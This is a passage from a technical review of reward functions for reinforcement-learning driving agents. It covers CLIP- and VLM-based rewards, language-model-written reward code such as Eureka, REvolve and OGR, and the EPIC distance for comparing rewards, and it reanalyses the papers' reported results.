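Huang and colleagues' reward contains more human decisions than VLM-RL's. They describe their two fixed sentences as "eliminating the need for task-specific prompt engineering", but people also wrote the ten risk sentences and chose the 11 detector classes, the length of the window and the limits. They added a rule that Qwen's answer counts as a clear road if everything detected is more than 50 metres away. The collision penalty and the vehicle-state terms are also hand-written. The reward is still zero-shot, since nobody trained the models on driving data for this task.

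### Calling a slow model less often

Huang and colleagues found that the gate opened on 11% to 66% of frames across four recorded drives, depending on how many people and bicycles were around. The average weighted by drive length is about 46%, so the gate avoids about half of the calls on these recordings. The rate also depends on the detector. On the busiest drive, it was 55% with the smallest of three YOLOv8 models and 71% with the largest.

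Even with the gate, Qwen is too slow to pause the simulator for each answer, so DriveVLM-RL splits training into three processes. The first drives the car and stores each step with an empty reward. The second fills in the rewards, running Qwen on its own graphics card at about one label per second. The third starts once enough steps have rewards, and updates the policy using only those steps.

If each call labels one step, calling Qwen for every step of a million-step run would take 11.6 days. It would take 1.3 days with the gate open 11% of the time and 7.6 days with it open 66% of the time.

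Delaying the reward doesn't change it, because the models are frozen and give a stored picture the same score at any time. The learning algorithm, SAC, can also use old experience. But the delay means the policy learns mostly from what an earlier version of itself did.

### Results among pedestrians and cyclists

The table shows how DriveVLM-RL did in the busier Town 2 traffic in which Huang and colleagues retrained the other methods, averaged over three training runs:

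| Reward | Collision rate | Routes per episode | Distance per episode | Collisions per km, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 0.190 | 3.97 | 1,347 m | 1.61 |
| VLM-RL | 0.407 | 2.77 | 807 m | 1.50 |
| LORD | 0.063 | 0.72 | 111 m | 60.9 |
| Revolve-auto | 0.930 | 3.65 | 1,284 m | 0.81 |
| Chen-SAC | 0.293 | 2.28 | 561 m | 2.71 |

DriveVLM-RL's collision rate is less than half of VLM-RL's. The rates varied little between runs (by 0.03 and 0.01), so the difference is unlikely to be chance. LORD's rate is lower still, but its car covered very little distance. DriveVLM-RL's lead in completed routes is less certain, because its figure has a standard deviation of 1.41.

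DriveVLM-RL shows no improvement over VLM-RL in reported collisions per kilometre, and Revolve-auto, which uses a reward written by a language model, does best. These figures are hard to reconcile with the other columns, where dividing distance by collision rate gives one collision every 7.1 km for DriveVLM-RL and every 2.0 km for VLM-RL. The collision rate seems to cover only the latest 100 episodes, so the per-kilometre figures may include crashes from earlier in training. If so, DriveVLM-RL's final policy is safer than VLM-RL's, but it didn't crash less per kilometre over the course of training.

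A car with a low collision rate can also fail in other ways. An episode ends after 3,000 metres, so if the average is 1,347 metres, at most 45% of episodes can have gone the full distance. Another 19% ended in a collision. If the two averages cover the same episodes, at least 36% must have ended because the car left its lane or got stuck.

The test results raise a similar issue. Each of the three policies per method drove ten fixed routes in Town 2, and a collision ended the drive, so the reported averages convert into numbers of drives:

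| Reward | Successes out of 30 | Collisions | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 17 | 6 | 7 |
| Chen-SAC | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| VLM-RL | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Revolve-auto | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| LORD | 0 | 2 | 28 |

DriveVLM-RL has the most successes, but if it were no better than VLM-RL, a gap of this size would still have a probability of about 0.3. It also crashed more often than VLM-RL (six against three), although both numbers are small. It succeeded more often because it had fewer failures of other kinds, presumably leaving the lane or getting stuck, whereas a reward that is better at detecting pedestrians should mainly have reduced collisions.

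Huang and colleagues put more weight on severity. The average collision speed was 1.75 km/h for DriveVLM-RL and 10.09 km/h for VLM-RL. Three runs at 0, 0 and 5.2 km/h would give DriveVLM-RL's average and its standard deviation of 3.02, so the low average probably comes from two policies that had almost no crashes and one that crashed at about walking pace.

VLM-RL's success rate fell from 0.93 in the 2024 experiments, where the only other traffic was cars, to 0.40 here. Its earlier success evidently depended partly on easy traffic.

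### Training without a collision penalty

If the frozen models recognise danger, the car should learn to avoid people even when hitting them carries no penalty. Huang and colleagues tested this by retraining three methods without a collision penalty. They also let the episode continue after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, so the policy could learn to avoid them only from the rest of the reward. Hitting another car still ended the episode, and the policy lost its future rewards.

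| Reward | Episodes in which the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Distance per episode | Distance per such episode | Collision rate with vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVLM-RL | 27.3% | 865 m | 3.2 km | 0.230 |
| VLM-RL | 33.7% | 1,024 m | 3.0 km | 0.170 |
| ChatScene-PPO | 32.7% | 1,390 m | 4.3 km | 0.813 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that DriveVLM-RL protects these road users best. It had the lowest share of episodes with such a collision and the fewest collisions over training, with 476 compared with 608 for VLM-RL and 556 for ChatScene-PPO. But its car covered the least distance per episode. Per kilometre, it had about as many of these collisions as VLM-RL and more than ChatScene-PPO, a hand-built reward for smooth driving that uses no frozen model. ChatScene-PPO's car averaged 15 km/h while the other two averaged 23 to 24, so driving slowly may have protected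 people more than the VLM did.

In the order of the table, the methods had 15, 12 and 14 test successes out of 30, which are too close to tell the methods apart. Removing the penalty changed each method's total by at most two, so the penalty seems to matter little for success on these short routes.

### Which part of the system helps?

Huang and colleagues removed three parts of DriveVLM-RL in turn. The success rate fell from 0.57 to 0.43 when the second score used top-down pictures instead of front-camera images, to 0.40 without the vehicle-state terms, and to 0.30 without the gate.

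Each of these variants was trained only once. The full system's average and spread are consistent with runs that had success rates of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so two of the three variants did about as well as its worst run, and only the version without a gate did clearly worse.

That version had Qwen describe every frame, and more reasoning made the driving worse. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's descriptions of empty roads were unreliable and that the extra calls made the labels fall further behind the policy. Slowing the simulator until the labels kept up would help show whether Qwen's errors or the delay made the driving worse. If it was the errors, the gate would be helping by limiting Qwen's effect on the reward.

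The result without vehicle-state terms is also odd. Huang and colleagues say that without these terms the car could earn a good score by barely moving, but it averaged 14.0 km/h in the test, almost the same as the full system's 14.5 km/h. In other studies, cars trained only on similarity scores hardly moved, and it isn't clear why this one behaved differently.

A larger VLM made little difference. The success rate was 0.43 with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.57 with the 4-billion one and 0.60 with the 8-billion one. The 2-billion and 8-billion results are again from single runs. Choosing one of ten sentences may be too easy for a stronger model to show an advantage.

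None of these experiments changes the number of frames. DriveVLM-RL differs from VLM-RL in its camera view, detector, extra sentences and limits, and any of these could explain its lower collision rate in training. A fair test would give Qwen only the latest frame and keep everything else the same. A second test would remove Qwen and choose the sentence from the detector's output, so that any person in view produced "A pedestrian is directly ahead on the road". If a car trained this way drove equally well, the system would need neither reasoning nor several frames.

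### Prompts that change with the scene

*DriveMind* also changes the sentences during training, but it writes them from a single top-down picture. A frozen CLIP model turns each picture into an embedding, and the program measures the distance to the nearest embedding in a store of recent ones:

$$\Delta_t = \min_{v' \in \mathcal{B}} \lVert v_t - v' \rVert$$

Here $v_t$ is the current embedding and $\mathcal{B}$ is the store. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the scene counts as new, and a small VLM, SmolVLM, writes one sentence for the present risk (e.g. "Car ahead brakes suddenly, risking crash") and one for the ideal outcome (e.g. "Brake smoothly to keep safe distance"). CLIP scores every picture against the latest pair of sentences until another new scene appears.

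This test can miss a slow change, because each picture is close to the one before it. The example sentences also rely on details the picture can't show. The scene description for the braking example mentions a red hatchback flashing its brake lights, but the input is a top-down map of lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. The ideal sentence is also an instruction, while Baumli and colleagues found that CLIP worked better with descriptions.

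The system is only partly frozen. GPT-4o-mini writes example answers for pictures from the drives, and SmolVLM is fine-tuned to reproduce them using small sets of added weights called adapters. CLIP and SmolVLM's original weights stay fixed. The reward isn't strictly zero-shot, because the sentences come from a model trained on driving scenes.

The final reward is the sum of four parts: a task reward, a product of vehicle-state terms, the CLIP score for the two sentences, and a small bonus for the predicted next picture. To compute the bonus, a small network predicts the next picture's embedding from the current one and the car's action, and the prediction is scored by its cosine similarity to CLIP's embedding of the ideal sentence. The network predicts only one time step ahead, which is too short to anticipate a pedestrian's decision to cross.

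In Town 2, DriveMind had a success rate of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for VLM-RL. DriveMind probably didn't rerun the baselines, which weakens the comparison. Its success rates and speeds for VLM-RL and seven other methods match those in the 2024 VLM-RL paper to the last reported digit. DriveMind's training collision rate also ended at around 0.75, no better than the 0.68 for VLM-RL in that paper.

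The ablations are more useful:

| Version of DriveMind | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.97 | 19.4 km/h |
| Without the one-step prediction | 0.87 | 19.2 km/h |
| Without the CLIP score | 0.67 | 17.6 km/h |
| Without vehicle-state terms | 0.00 | 0.58 km/h |

The hand-written vehicle-state terms get the car moving, and the CLIP score then seems to make it more reliable. If each of the three policies drove ten routes, the drop in success rate from 0.97 to 0.67 means 20 successes instead of 29. A difference that large would have a probability of about 0.006 if the score had no effect. This is some of the best evidence that a pretrained model adds something to the vehicle-state terms. But no version in the ablations keeps the same two sentences throughout, so they can't show whether changing the sentences helps.

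Writing a new pair of sentences takes 2,975 milliseconds, and everything else takes about 9 milliseconds per step. Since a new scene comes up about once in 100 steps, *DriveMind* reports an average of 39 milliseconds per step and describes this as close to real time. Each scene change still brings a three-second wait, although a background process can write the new sentences while the car continues with the old ones. Over a million steps, writing takes about 8 hours, compared with 34 days if SmolVLM wrote new sentences at every step.

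### Putting the speed into the sentence

Motion can also enter the reward as text. *Found-RL* (Qu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) does this because CLIP can't tell from a picture how fast the car is going. It combines four speed bands, six route commands (such as turning left at an intersection) and 30 actions (such as braking while going straight) into 720 sentences. At each step, the program looks up the car's speed and command and keeps only the 30 sentences that match. CLIP then compares the picture with those sentences and turns the cosine similarities into probabilities.

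The reward depends on how far the action taken stands out from the alternatives:

$$r_{\text{raw}} = \max\left(0,\; P(\text{action taken}) - \max P(\text{dissimilar action})\right)$$

Suppose the car brakes, and CLIP gives braking a probability of 0.40 and the most likely dissimilar action 0.10, so the margin is 0.30. "Braking hard" is too similar to braking to count as the alternative. The program then compares the margin with its recent average. If that average is 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the bonus is 1, the highest possible value. The program multiplies the bonus by a weight and adds it to a hand-built reward.

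This tells CLIP how fast the agent's own car is going, but nothing about how a pedestrian or another car is moving.

The CLIP model is also not frozen. Qu and colleagues trained it on 1.37 million recorded steps from expert driving programs, so the bonus mostly measures whether the car does what an expert would do given a similar image. This makes the bonus a learned reward, closer to imitation than to a zero-shot description of the task.

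In the training town of the NoCrash benchmark, the bonus barely changed the success rate, which was 0.65 with it and 0.66 without. Collisions with vehicles fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per kilometre. The hand-built reward already lowered the desired speed as the car approached an obstacle, so the CLIP bonus may have added something beyond this explicit distance rule. However, there were only three training runs and their results varied widely, so the reduction in collisions is only suggestive.

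The system mainly improves speed. Several simulators run at once and send their requests to a shared queue, and a server answers them in batches while the cars keep driving. Each answer includes its simulator and time-step numbers, so the program can attach it to the right experience later. If an answer never arrives, the step still has its hand-built reward, whereas a step in DriveVLM-RL is unusable until it has a label.

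Qu and colleagues use CLIP for the reward because it can score nearly every step. The generative VLMs they tested processed between 0.4 and 1.3 frames per second, while the trained policy runs at about 500. They instead use generative models to suggest actions, and the policy learns partly by imitating those suggestions.

*COVLM-RL* (Li, Cai et al., 2025) uses a VLM only for guidance of this kind. The VLM identifies the most important object in view, predicts what the object will do, and recommends an action such as slowing down. The policy takes the recommendation as input, but the reward is a hand-built sum of collision, speed and lane terms, so any improvement is not evidence about VLM rewards.

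*DriveReward* (2026) uses a generative VLM with 1 billion parameters, trained for driving, as the reward model. The model writes out its reasoning before it scores a planned path, but its only camera input is the current front image, so it doesn't reason over several frames. Its developers also trained it to match the internal features of a 3D geometry model so that it could judge whether a path leaves the drivable area. DriveVLM-RL's ten sentences can't express this judgement, and its reward gets the car's lane position from the simulator instead.

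## Can a language model write the reward function instead?

A frozen language model can also write a short program, before the car starts driving, that computes the reward from variables the simulator already tracks, such as the car's speed, its lane and whether it has hit anything. The program runs at every step without the model. After training, the model receives the results and revises the program.

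People who design rewards by hand work in much the same way. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error. The paper's system, also called Eureka, has GPT-4 do this instead.

### How Eureka writes and revises a reward

Eureka works on simulated robots:

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines the available variables, without any existing reward.
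2. It writes 16 reward functions independently of each other.
3. A policy trains on each one, and a fitness function measures how well the policy does the task.
4. A program summarises the training run of the best reward, listing the fitness score and the value of each reward term at several points.
5. GPT-4 receives the best reward and this summary, and writes 16 new versions.

One search has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, which makes up to 400 reward functions.

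The fitness function can be a sparse measure such as a success rate, which is enough to identify the best of 16 trained policies. The generated reward gives the agent feedback at every step, but people still have to define success.

One of the published examples is for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. With simpler variable names, the first draft is:

```python
rotation = exp(-20 * rotation_error)
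reach = fingertip_distance
reward = rotation + reach
```

The first term rises as the object gets closer to the target orientation. The second rises as the nearest fingertip moves away from the object, which is presumably a mistake. The revised version is:

```python
rotation = exp(-30 * rotation_error)
reach = exp(-10 * fingertip_distance)
if spin_speed > 0.5:
    spin_penalty = exp(-5 * (spin_speed - 0.5))
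else:
    spin_penalty = 0
reward = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * reach - 0.2 * spin_penalty
```

The revision corrects the second term, which is now highest when a fingertip touches the object. It also adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but the penalty is larger for spinning slightly too fast (0.19 at a speed of 0.51) than for spinning much too fast (about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5). Ma and colleagues present the new term as one of Eureka's improvements. The search keeps whatever leads to a good fitness score, even if a term doesn't do what its name suggests.

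Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 kinds of robot and compared its rewards with those written by the benchmarks' designers. They report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since their detailed results show that Eureka matched or beat the human reward on 24 of the 29 tasks.

Revision contributed a lot to this, as two rounds of 16 rewards worked better than 32 first drafts. When GPT-4 received only the fitness score, and not the values of the reward's separate terms, the average normalised score on one of the two benchmarks fell by 28.6%. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 also lowered performance, so stronger current models would probably write better first drafts.

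Ma and colleagues ran a separate search for each task, so these results show that the method works on many tasks, but not that a finished reward works in a new environment. They came closest to testing this when they took a reward written for turning a pen to random orientations and used it to fine-tune a policy to spin the pen continuously. The hand and the simulator stayed the same.

### Asking people which car drives better

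A fitness function for driving has to weigh speed against safety and comfort, which brings back the problem of hand-chosen weights. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fitness function with human judgement. People watch pairs of videos of trained policies and choose the one that drives better. The Elo system, which is used to rank chess players, turns their choices into fitness scores. They also give feedback that goes into the language model's next prompt.

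REvolve also searches more widely than Eureka, which builds only on the best reward of each round. REvolve keeps 13 groups of rewards and has GPT-4 Turbo change one existing reward or combine two. The search runs for seven generations of 16 rewards each. REvolve gives GPT-4 Turbo only some of the simulator's variables, under unusual names, and does not mention the simulator, so that the model is less likely to copy a reward it memorised in pretraining.

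For the driving task, Hazra and colleagues used AirSim, a three-dimensional simulator, and trained a policy for 500,000 steps on each reward. A new group of people then compared the best policies. REvolve's policy had a rating of 1,575, compared with 1,499 for Eureka with human feedback and 1,397 for a hand-built reward whose weights came from an exhaustive search. A human driver had 1,586. Under the usual Elo formula, the probability that someone prefers policy A to policy B is

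$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the ratings. People should therefore prefer REvolve's policy to the hand-built reward's about 74% of the time and to Eureka's about 61% of the time. Hazra and colleagues used only two random seeds because of the cost, so the lead over Eureka is uncertain.

They also tested whether the finished reward works elsewhere. They took the best reward from the search and trained new policies on it in two other AirSim environments. One had marked lanes and a different landscape, with similar traffic, and the other had more cars, which were actively manoeuvring. The table shows how many steps the car lasted on average:

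| Driver | New landscape, out of 1,500 steps | Busier traffic, out of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| REvolve | 1,146 | 135 |
| Eureka | 759 | 99 |
| Hand-built reward | 710 | 71 |
| Human | 1,500 | 1,000 |

This tests the reward directly, because the policies had a chance to learn the new environment. REvolve's reward was best in both, although the results varied a lot between episodes or runs. In busier traffic, the car trained with it still lasted less than a seventh of the episode. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the policy's vision network sometimes missed oncoming cars, in which case a better reward wouldn't have helped much.

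The hand-written fitness score makes the gap look much smaller. In the busier traffic, it gives REvolve's car 0.68 and the human driver 0.75, although the human lasted about seven times as long. A search that relied on this score would give little advantage to a car that survives. Huang and colleagues used REvolve as a baseline in CARLA, where it was one of the strongest competitors to their own reward.

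### Generating the reward and the lessons together

AutoReward (Han and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar loop to highway driving. A language model writes a reward, a policy trains on it to completion, and the language model then revises the reward. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) reran AutoReward on a multi-lane overtaking task in CARLA as a baseline for their own system, OGR.

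OGR also generates a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that usually goes from easy to hard. The tasks differ in how dense the traffic is and how fast the other cars drive. *LearningFlow* (2025), an earlier system for urban driving, also generates rewards and curricula, but Peng and colleagues argue that the two can become mismatched because it generates them independently. OGR therefore has a coordinating agent that sets a goal for both.

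All of OGR's agents are copies of GPT-4o with different prompts. They receive a description of the task, the code that defines the available variables and, after the first stage, training statistics and video of the policy. Training has five stages of 1,000 episodes. In each stage, OGR generates five reward-curriculum pairs and trains a policy on each. One agent then scores clips of the policies' driving, and another uses those scores and the test results to choose which policy continues to the next stage.

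In the first stage, GPT-4o treated collisions as a minor concern because there was little traffic. The published sample of its code gives 100 points for reaching the destination and at most 0.05 points per step for progress. Without discounting, a car would need 2,000 steps at the maximum progress reward to earn as much as it gets for arriving.

The table shows success rates over 100 test drives per traffic level. A success means reaching the destination in time without a collision.

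| Method | Source of reward | Source of curriculum | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Expert | None | 69% | 62% |
| PPO with curriculum | Expert | Expert | 83% | 77% |
| AutoReward, first draft | Language model | None | 60% | 48% |
| AutoReward, after five revisions | Language model | None | 76% | 70% |
| *LearningFlow* | Language model | Language model | 90% | 85% |
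| OGR | VLM | VLM | 95% | 93% |

AutoReward gives the clearest evidence about the reward's effect, because it has no curriculum and Peng and colleagues kept the learning algorithm's settings the same. Five revisions of the reward raised the success rate in dense traffic from 48% to 70%, and chance in the test drives is unlikely to explain that gain. There is weaker support for Peng and colleagues' conclusion that the revised reward significantly outperforms the expert's, because a gap of 8 points or more in dense traffic would have a probability of about 0.3 even if the policies trained with the two rewards were equally good.

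OGR's higher success rate could come largely from the curriculum. An expert's curriculum alone raised the success rate in dense traffic by 15 points, about twice the gain from AutoReward's revised reward. OGR also selects the best of five policies after every stage, which could also help. Combining OGR's curriculum with the expert's reward would show how much the generated rewards contribute, but Peng and colleagues don't include that experiment.

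The paper also applies OGR to merging and to intersections without traffic lights, where it succeeded in 90% to 99% of drives in dense traffic. The paper describes this as generalisation, but the whole process was rerun for each scenario with a changed task description, generating new rewards and training new policies. The results show that OGR needs little adaptation by people. They don't show whether a reward written for overtaking would also work for merging, and there are no baselines for these scenarios.

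The real-world tests used small wheeled robots, one driven by the trained policy and the other by a person. A motion-capture system measured their positions 200 times a second. Peng and colleagues report that the policy-driven robot completed all five manoeuvres, but they don't say how many trials they ran. This is some evidence that the policies work outside CARLA when they receive very accurate positions. The tests don't evaluate the reward functions, because the policies were already trained.

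### Code compared with similarity rewards

Finished reward code takes even less compute to run than CLIP, since it needs only a few arithmetic operations per step. Most of the compute goes into finding the code. One generation of REvolve took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs, so a full search would take about two weeks and 5,600 GPU-hours. CLIP needs no such search, although designers may also need several training runs to choose its sentences and limits.

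More recent methods try to make the search more efficient. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, say that getting good reward code often requires human intervention, many model queries and repeated training. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, argue that existing searches make poor use of feedback from earlier rounds. They organise their own search as a tree.

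Huang and colleagues count REvolve and AutoReward among methods that depend on a large model while the car is driving, which would make them too slow for real use. This appears to be wrong, because both use the language model to write and revise code between training runs, and the trained policy drives without it.

Code is also much easier to audit than a CLIP cosine similarity. Anyone who can program could find the backwards penalty in Eureka's reward, while nobody can tell from CLIP's weights why it scores one road higher than another. But people still have to read the code, and a search can produce hundreds of functions.

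Huang and colleagues' main objection is that reward code needs exact data on the speeds and positions of other vehicles, which may not be available. This is rarely a problem in a simulator. In REvolve, for example, the driving policy receives camera images while the reward uses the simulator's variables. The objection matters more for a car that learns on real roads, but Huang and colleagues' own reward would have a similar problem there because its vehicle-state terms also need exact measurements.

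Missing variables are a more serious limitation. The sample function from OGR receives whether the car has arrived, stayed in its lane, collided or run out of time, along with its progress, speed, acceleration and the speed limit. It doesn't receive the distance to the next car, so it can't penalise driving dangerously close until there is a collision. OGR partly addresses this by letting GPT-4o request missing variables, which a person then decides whether to add.

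When Eureka started from a human-written reward, it did better than either the human reward or Eureka alone on every task Ma and colleagues tried. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. Even so, somebody has to anticipate what the car will meet. A fallen tree or a police officer's hand signal would need its own variable in the code, while a similarity reward is computed from an image that already includes it, although the reward may not score it sensibly.

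### Does a revised reward still count as zero-shot?

Ma and colleagues use "zero-shot" for Eureka's first draft, and this fits the strict meaning, since GPT-4 has not yet received any training results.

The revised reward is no longer zero-shot in this sense. The language model's weights stay frozen, but its prompt now contains results from policies trained on the task, and the search keeps the reward that led to the best policy. REvolve is even further from zero-shot because it uses human comparisons, much like a reward learned from preferences. It needs about 1,400 of them, with 10 people each judging 20 pairs of videos in each of seven generations.

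Huang and colleagues tuned their CLIP reward too, but they adjusted only a few numbers, while Eureka and REvolve can rewrite the whole formula.

This difference matters for generalisation because repeated revision can fit a reward too closely to its training set-up, just as trial and error can with a hand-built one. A first draft can't be fitted to training results in this way, but it may be a worse reward. In Peng and colleagues' test, AutoReward's first draft tied with the expert's reward on an empty road and did worse at every other traffic level. AutoReward moved ahead only after revision.

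## How well do frozen models judge unfamiliar driving scenes?

Papers on driving rewards use the word "generalisation" for three different tests:

1. A scoring test checks whether the reward model gives correct scores to scenes from a new place. No policy has to train or drive.
2. A transfer test takes a policy that trained on the reward in one place and measures how well it drives in another.
3. A retraining test keeps the reward unchanged and trains a new policy on it in a new environment.

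Hazra and colleagues ran a retraining test when they reused REvolve's best reward in two more AirSim environments. Running a trained driving agent in held-out CARLA towns is a transfer test. Scoring tests are less common, but they most directly test the claim that a model pretrained on billions of images can judge roads it has never seen.

A reward can pass one of these tests and fail another. A trained policy normally drives without the reward model, so even if CLIP ranked every scene in a new town backwards, the car would drive the same way there.

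In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain why a good policy is weak evidence for a good reward. The same argument applies to driving. Suppose people prefer passing a parked van on a clear road to waiting behind it, and prefer waiting to squeezing past a cyclist, but a faulty reward ranks waiting last. If the road beside the van is always clear in the training town, policies trained on the correct and the faulty reward will both pass the van, so their behaviour won't reveal the fault. A new policy trained on the faulty reward in a town full of cyclists will squeeze past them.

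They also ran an experiment in which a simulated point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Policies trained in one maze failed the transfer test, running straight into the wall after the researchers moved it. But the two best learned rewards passed the retraining test: new policies trained on them in the changed maze had returns of −5.0 and −6.3, compared with −6.6 for the true reward, where closer to zero is better. With another learned reward, the policy trained alongside it in the original maze did well, with a return of −5.4, but a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward had a return of −27.3.

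### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Gleave and colleagues instead propose comparing two reward functions directly, using the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. Rocamonde and colleagues used a simplified version of it to check CLIP's scores for kneeling.

The full calculation starts by removing differences that can't affect which policy is best, such as a bonus for approaching the goal that the agent loses again by moving away. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, the adjusted reward is

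$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and actions. As in the kneeling test, the distance is then $D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1, R_2) = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a large sample of steps.

If a reward depends only on the picture the agent ends up with, as CLIP's cosine does, the adjustment subtracts the same number from every score and leaves the correlation unchanged. To test such a reward in a new town, one could therefore have people label some frames and correlate the labels with the scores. Here is an invented example with four frames from each of two towns:

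| Frame | Human label | Score in familiar town | Score in unfamiliar town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Safe | 1 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dangerous | 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Dangerous | 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Correlation with label | | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| EPIC distance | | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The same four numbers occur in both towns, but in the unfamiliar one the dangerous frames score higher.

The distance also depends on the mix of frames. With yes-or-no labels, the correlation is

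$$\rho = \frac{(m_{\text{safe}} - m_{\text{danger}})\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}$$

where the $m$ terms are the average scores of the two groups, $p$ is the share of dangerous frames and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores. Suppose only 1% of the frames in the familiar town were dangerous, and the scores within each group stayed the same. The correlation would fall from 0.71 to 0.20 and the distance would rise from 0.38 to 0.63, with no change in the model. A fair comparison between towns needs a similar share of danger in each.

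A test sample can also miss a fault in a reward model if it rarely includes the situations where the fault appears. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one everywhere except near one spot, where it was higher than the reward at the goal. On steps from random movement, which rarely reached the spot, its distance from the true reward was only 0.017. On a mixture of random and expert movement, the distance was 0.40, and policies trained on this reward did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. The same kind of fault could go undetected in a driving test set without near misses.

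A small distance does guarantee something. Gleave and colleagues prove that training on $R_2$ instead of $R_1$ lowers the best achievable return under $R_1$ by at most

$$\frac{16K\lVert R_1\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)$$

where $K$ is at least 1 and grows if the sample covers the two best policies' behaviour poorly. But the guarantee is loose. If every reward is +1 or −1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, no two returns can differ by more than 200. Even with $K = 1$, the bound is then informative only if the distance is below 0.125, which requires a correlation above about 0.97.

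Adding a constant to every reward also leaves EPIC unchanged. That is correct if the drive never ends, as the theory assumes. But when a crash ends the episode, the constant acts as a survival bonus, as it did for LORD. Constants also matter in VLM-RL because its limits are fixed. A frozen model could therefore rank unfamiliar scenes perfectly and still train a bad policy on them.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC's adjustment step because it evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023), a framework for reward distances, points out that EPIC draws the states before and after a transition independently, so the car could be at a junction in one state and on a motorway in the next. This would be a problem for a reward that scores motion, but not for one that scores single pictures.

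### DriveMind's test on real images

*DriveMind* tests its reward on real images without using labels. It compares the contrasting-goal CLIP scores of 10,000 frames from BDD100K, a collection of dash-cam recordings, with those from CARLA's Town 2, where the policy trained.

| | CARLA Town 2 | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.130 | 0.118 |
| Standard deviation | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Frames with a positive score | 88.0% | 77.4% |
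| Frames with a negative score | 12.0% | 22.6% |

*DriveMind* also reports two measures of how far apart the distributions are. The Wasserstein distance, the average amount scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, is 0.028. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is 0.105. *DriveMind* concludes from these low values that the reward transfers effectively to real driving.

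That conclusion doesn't follow. In the invented example above, both measures would be exactly zero even though the model ranks the unfamiliar town's frames the wrong way round. Two distributions can also differ when the model scores correctly, because more dangerous roads should get lower scores. The share of negative scores nearly doubled on the real images, but without labels we can't tell whether those streets were riskier or the model made more mistakes on them.

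The real images also lose most of their realism before CLIP scores them, because a separate pretrained model converts each dash-cam frame into a top-down map of roads and vehicles, similar to the maps from CARLA. Glare, rain and unusual vehicles therefore affect the score only through that conversion. The result is some evidence that the whole pipeline gives scores in a usable range on real data, which matters for a reward with fixed limits, but it isn't evidence that the scores are right.

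### Judging planned paths on real streets

*DriveReward* has labels. Its images come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recordings of real driving. NAVSIM takes a path that the car might follow over the next few seconds, and a program uses the recorded positions of vehicles and road edges to work out how the path would turn out. It combines the results into a score:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

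NC is 0 if the car is at fault in a collision, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC the time to collision, and C comfort.

Recorded driving contains few mistakes, so a reward model trained or tested only on it would rarely encounter bad driving. *DriveReward* therefore adds counterfactual paths, which the car could have taken but didn't. Some come from a store of paths driven in similar states of motion, and others from planning models. In one example, the instruction is to go straight, but the path changes lane to the left and hits the vehicle ahead.

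Each path has seven labels, five of which come from NAVSIM's program. Another compares the path's end point with the human driver's to check whether it follows the navigation command. The last one is legality, meaning red lights and solid lines, and a large frozen VLM, Qwen3.5-35B, provides it. The dataset has about 200,000 samples. The benchmark uses 5,000 more from NAVSIM's test set and reports five of the labels:

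| Model | Collision | Drivable area | Command | Legality | Error in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 2B, frozen | 29.6% | 61.4% | 67.2% | 67.5% | 0.62 |
| InternVL3 8B, frozen | 64.2% | 63.7% | 64.2% | 69.3% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 4B, frozen | 60.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% | 59.3% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B, frozen | 58.8% | 62.4% | 71.4% | 73.8% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, frozen | 30.3% | 59.3% | 74.4% | 80.6% | 0.57 |
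| Qwen3.5 4B, frozen | 59.9% | 61.5% | 80.1% | 78.8% | 0.60 |
| InternVL3 1B, fine-tuned | 72.2% | 75.6% | 95.5% | 92.2% | 0.34 |
| DriveReward 1B, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 81.2% | 99.9% | 97.6% | 0.23 |

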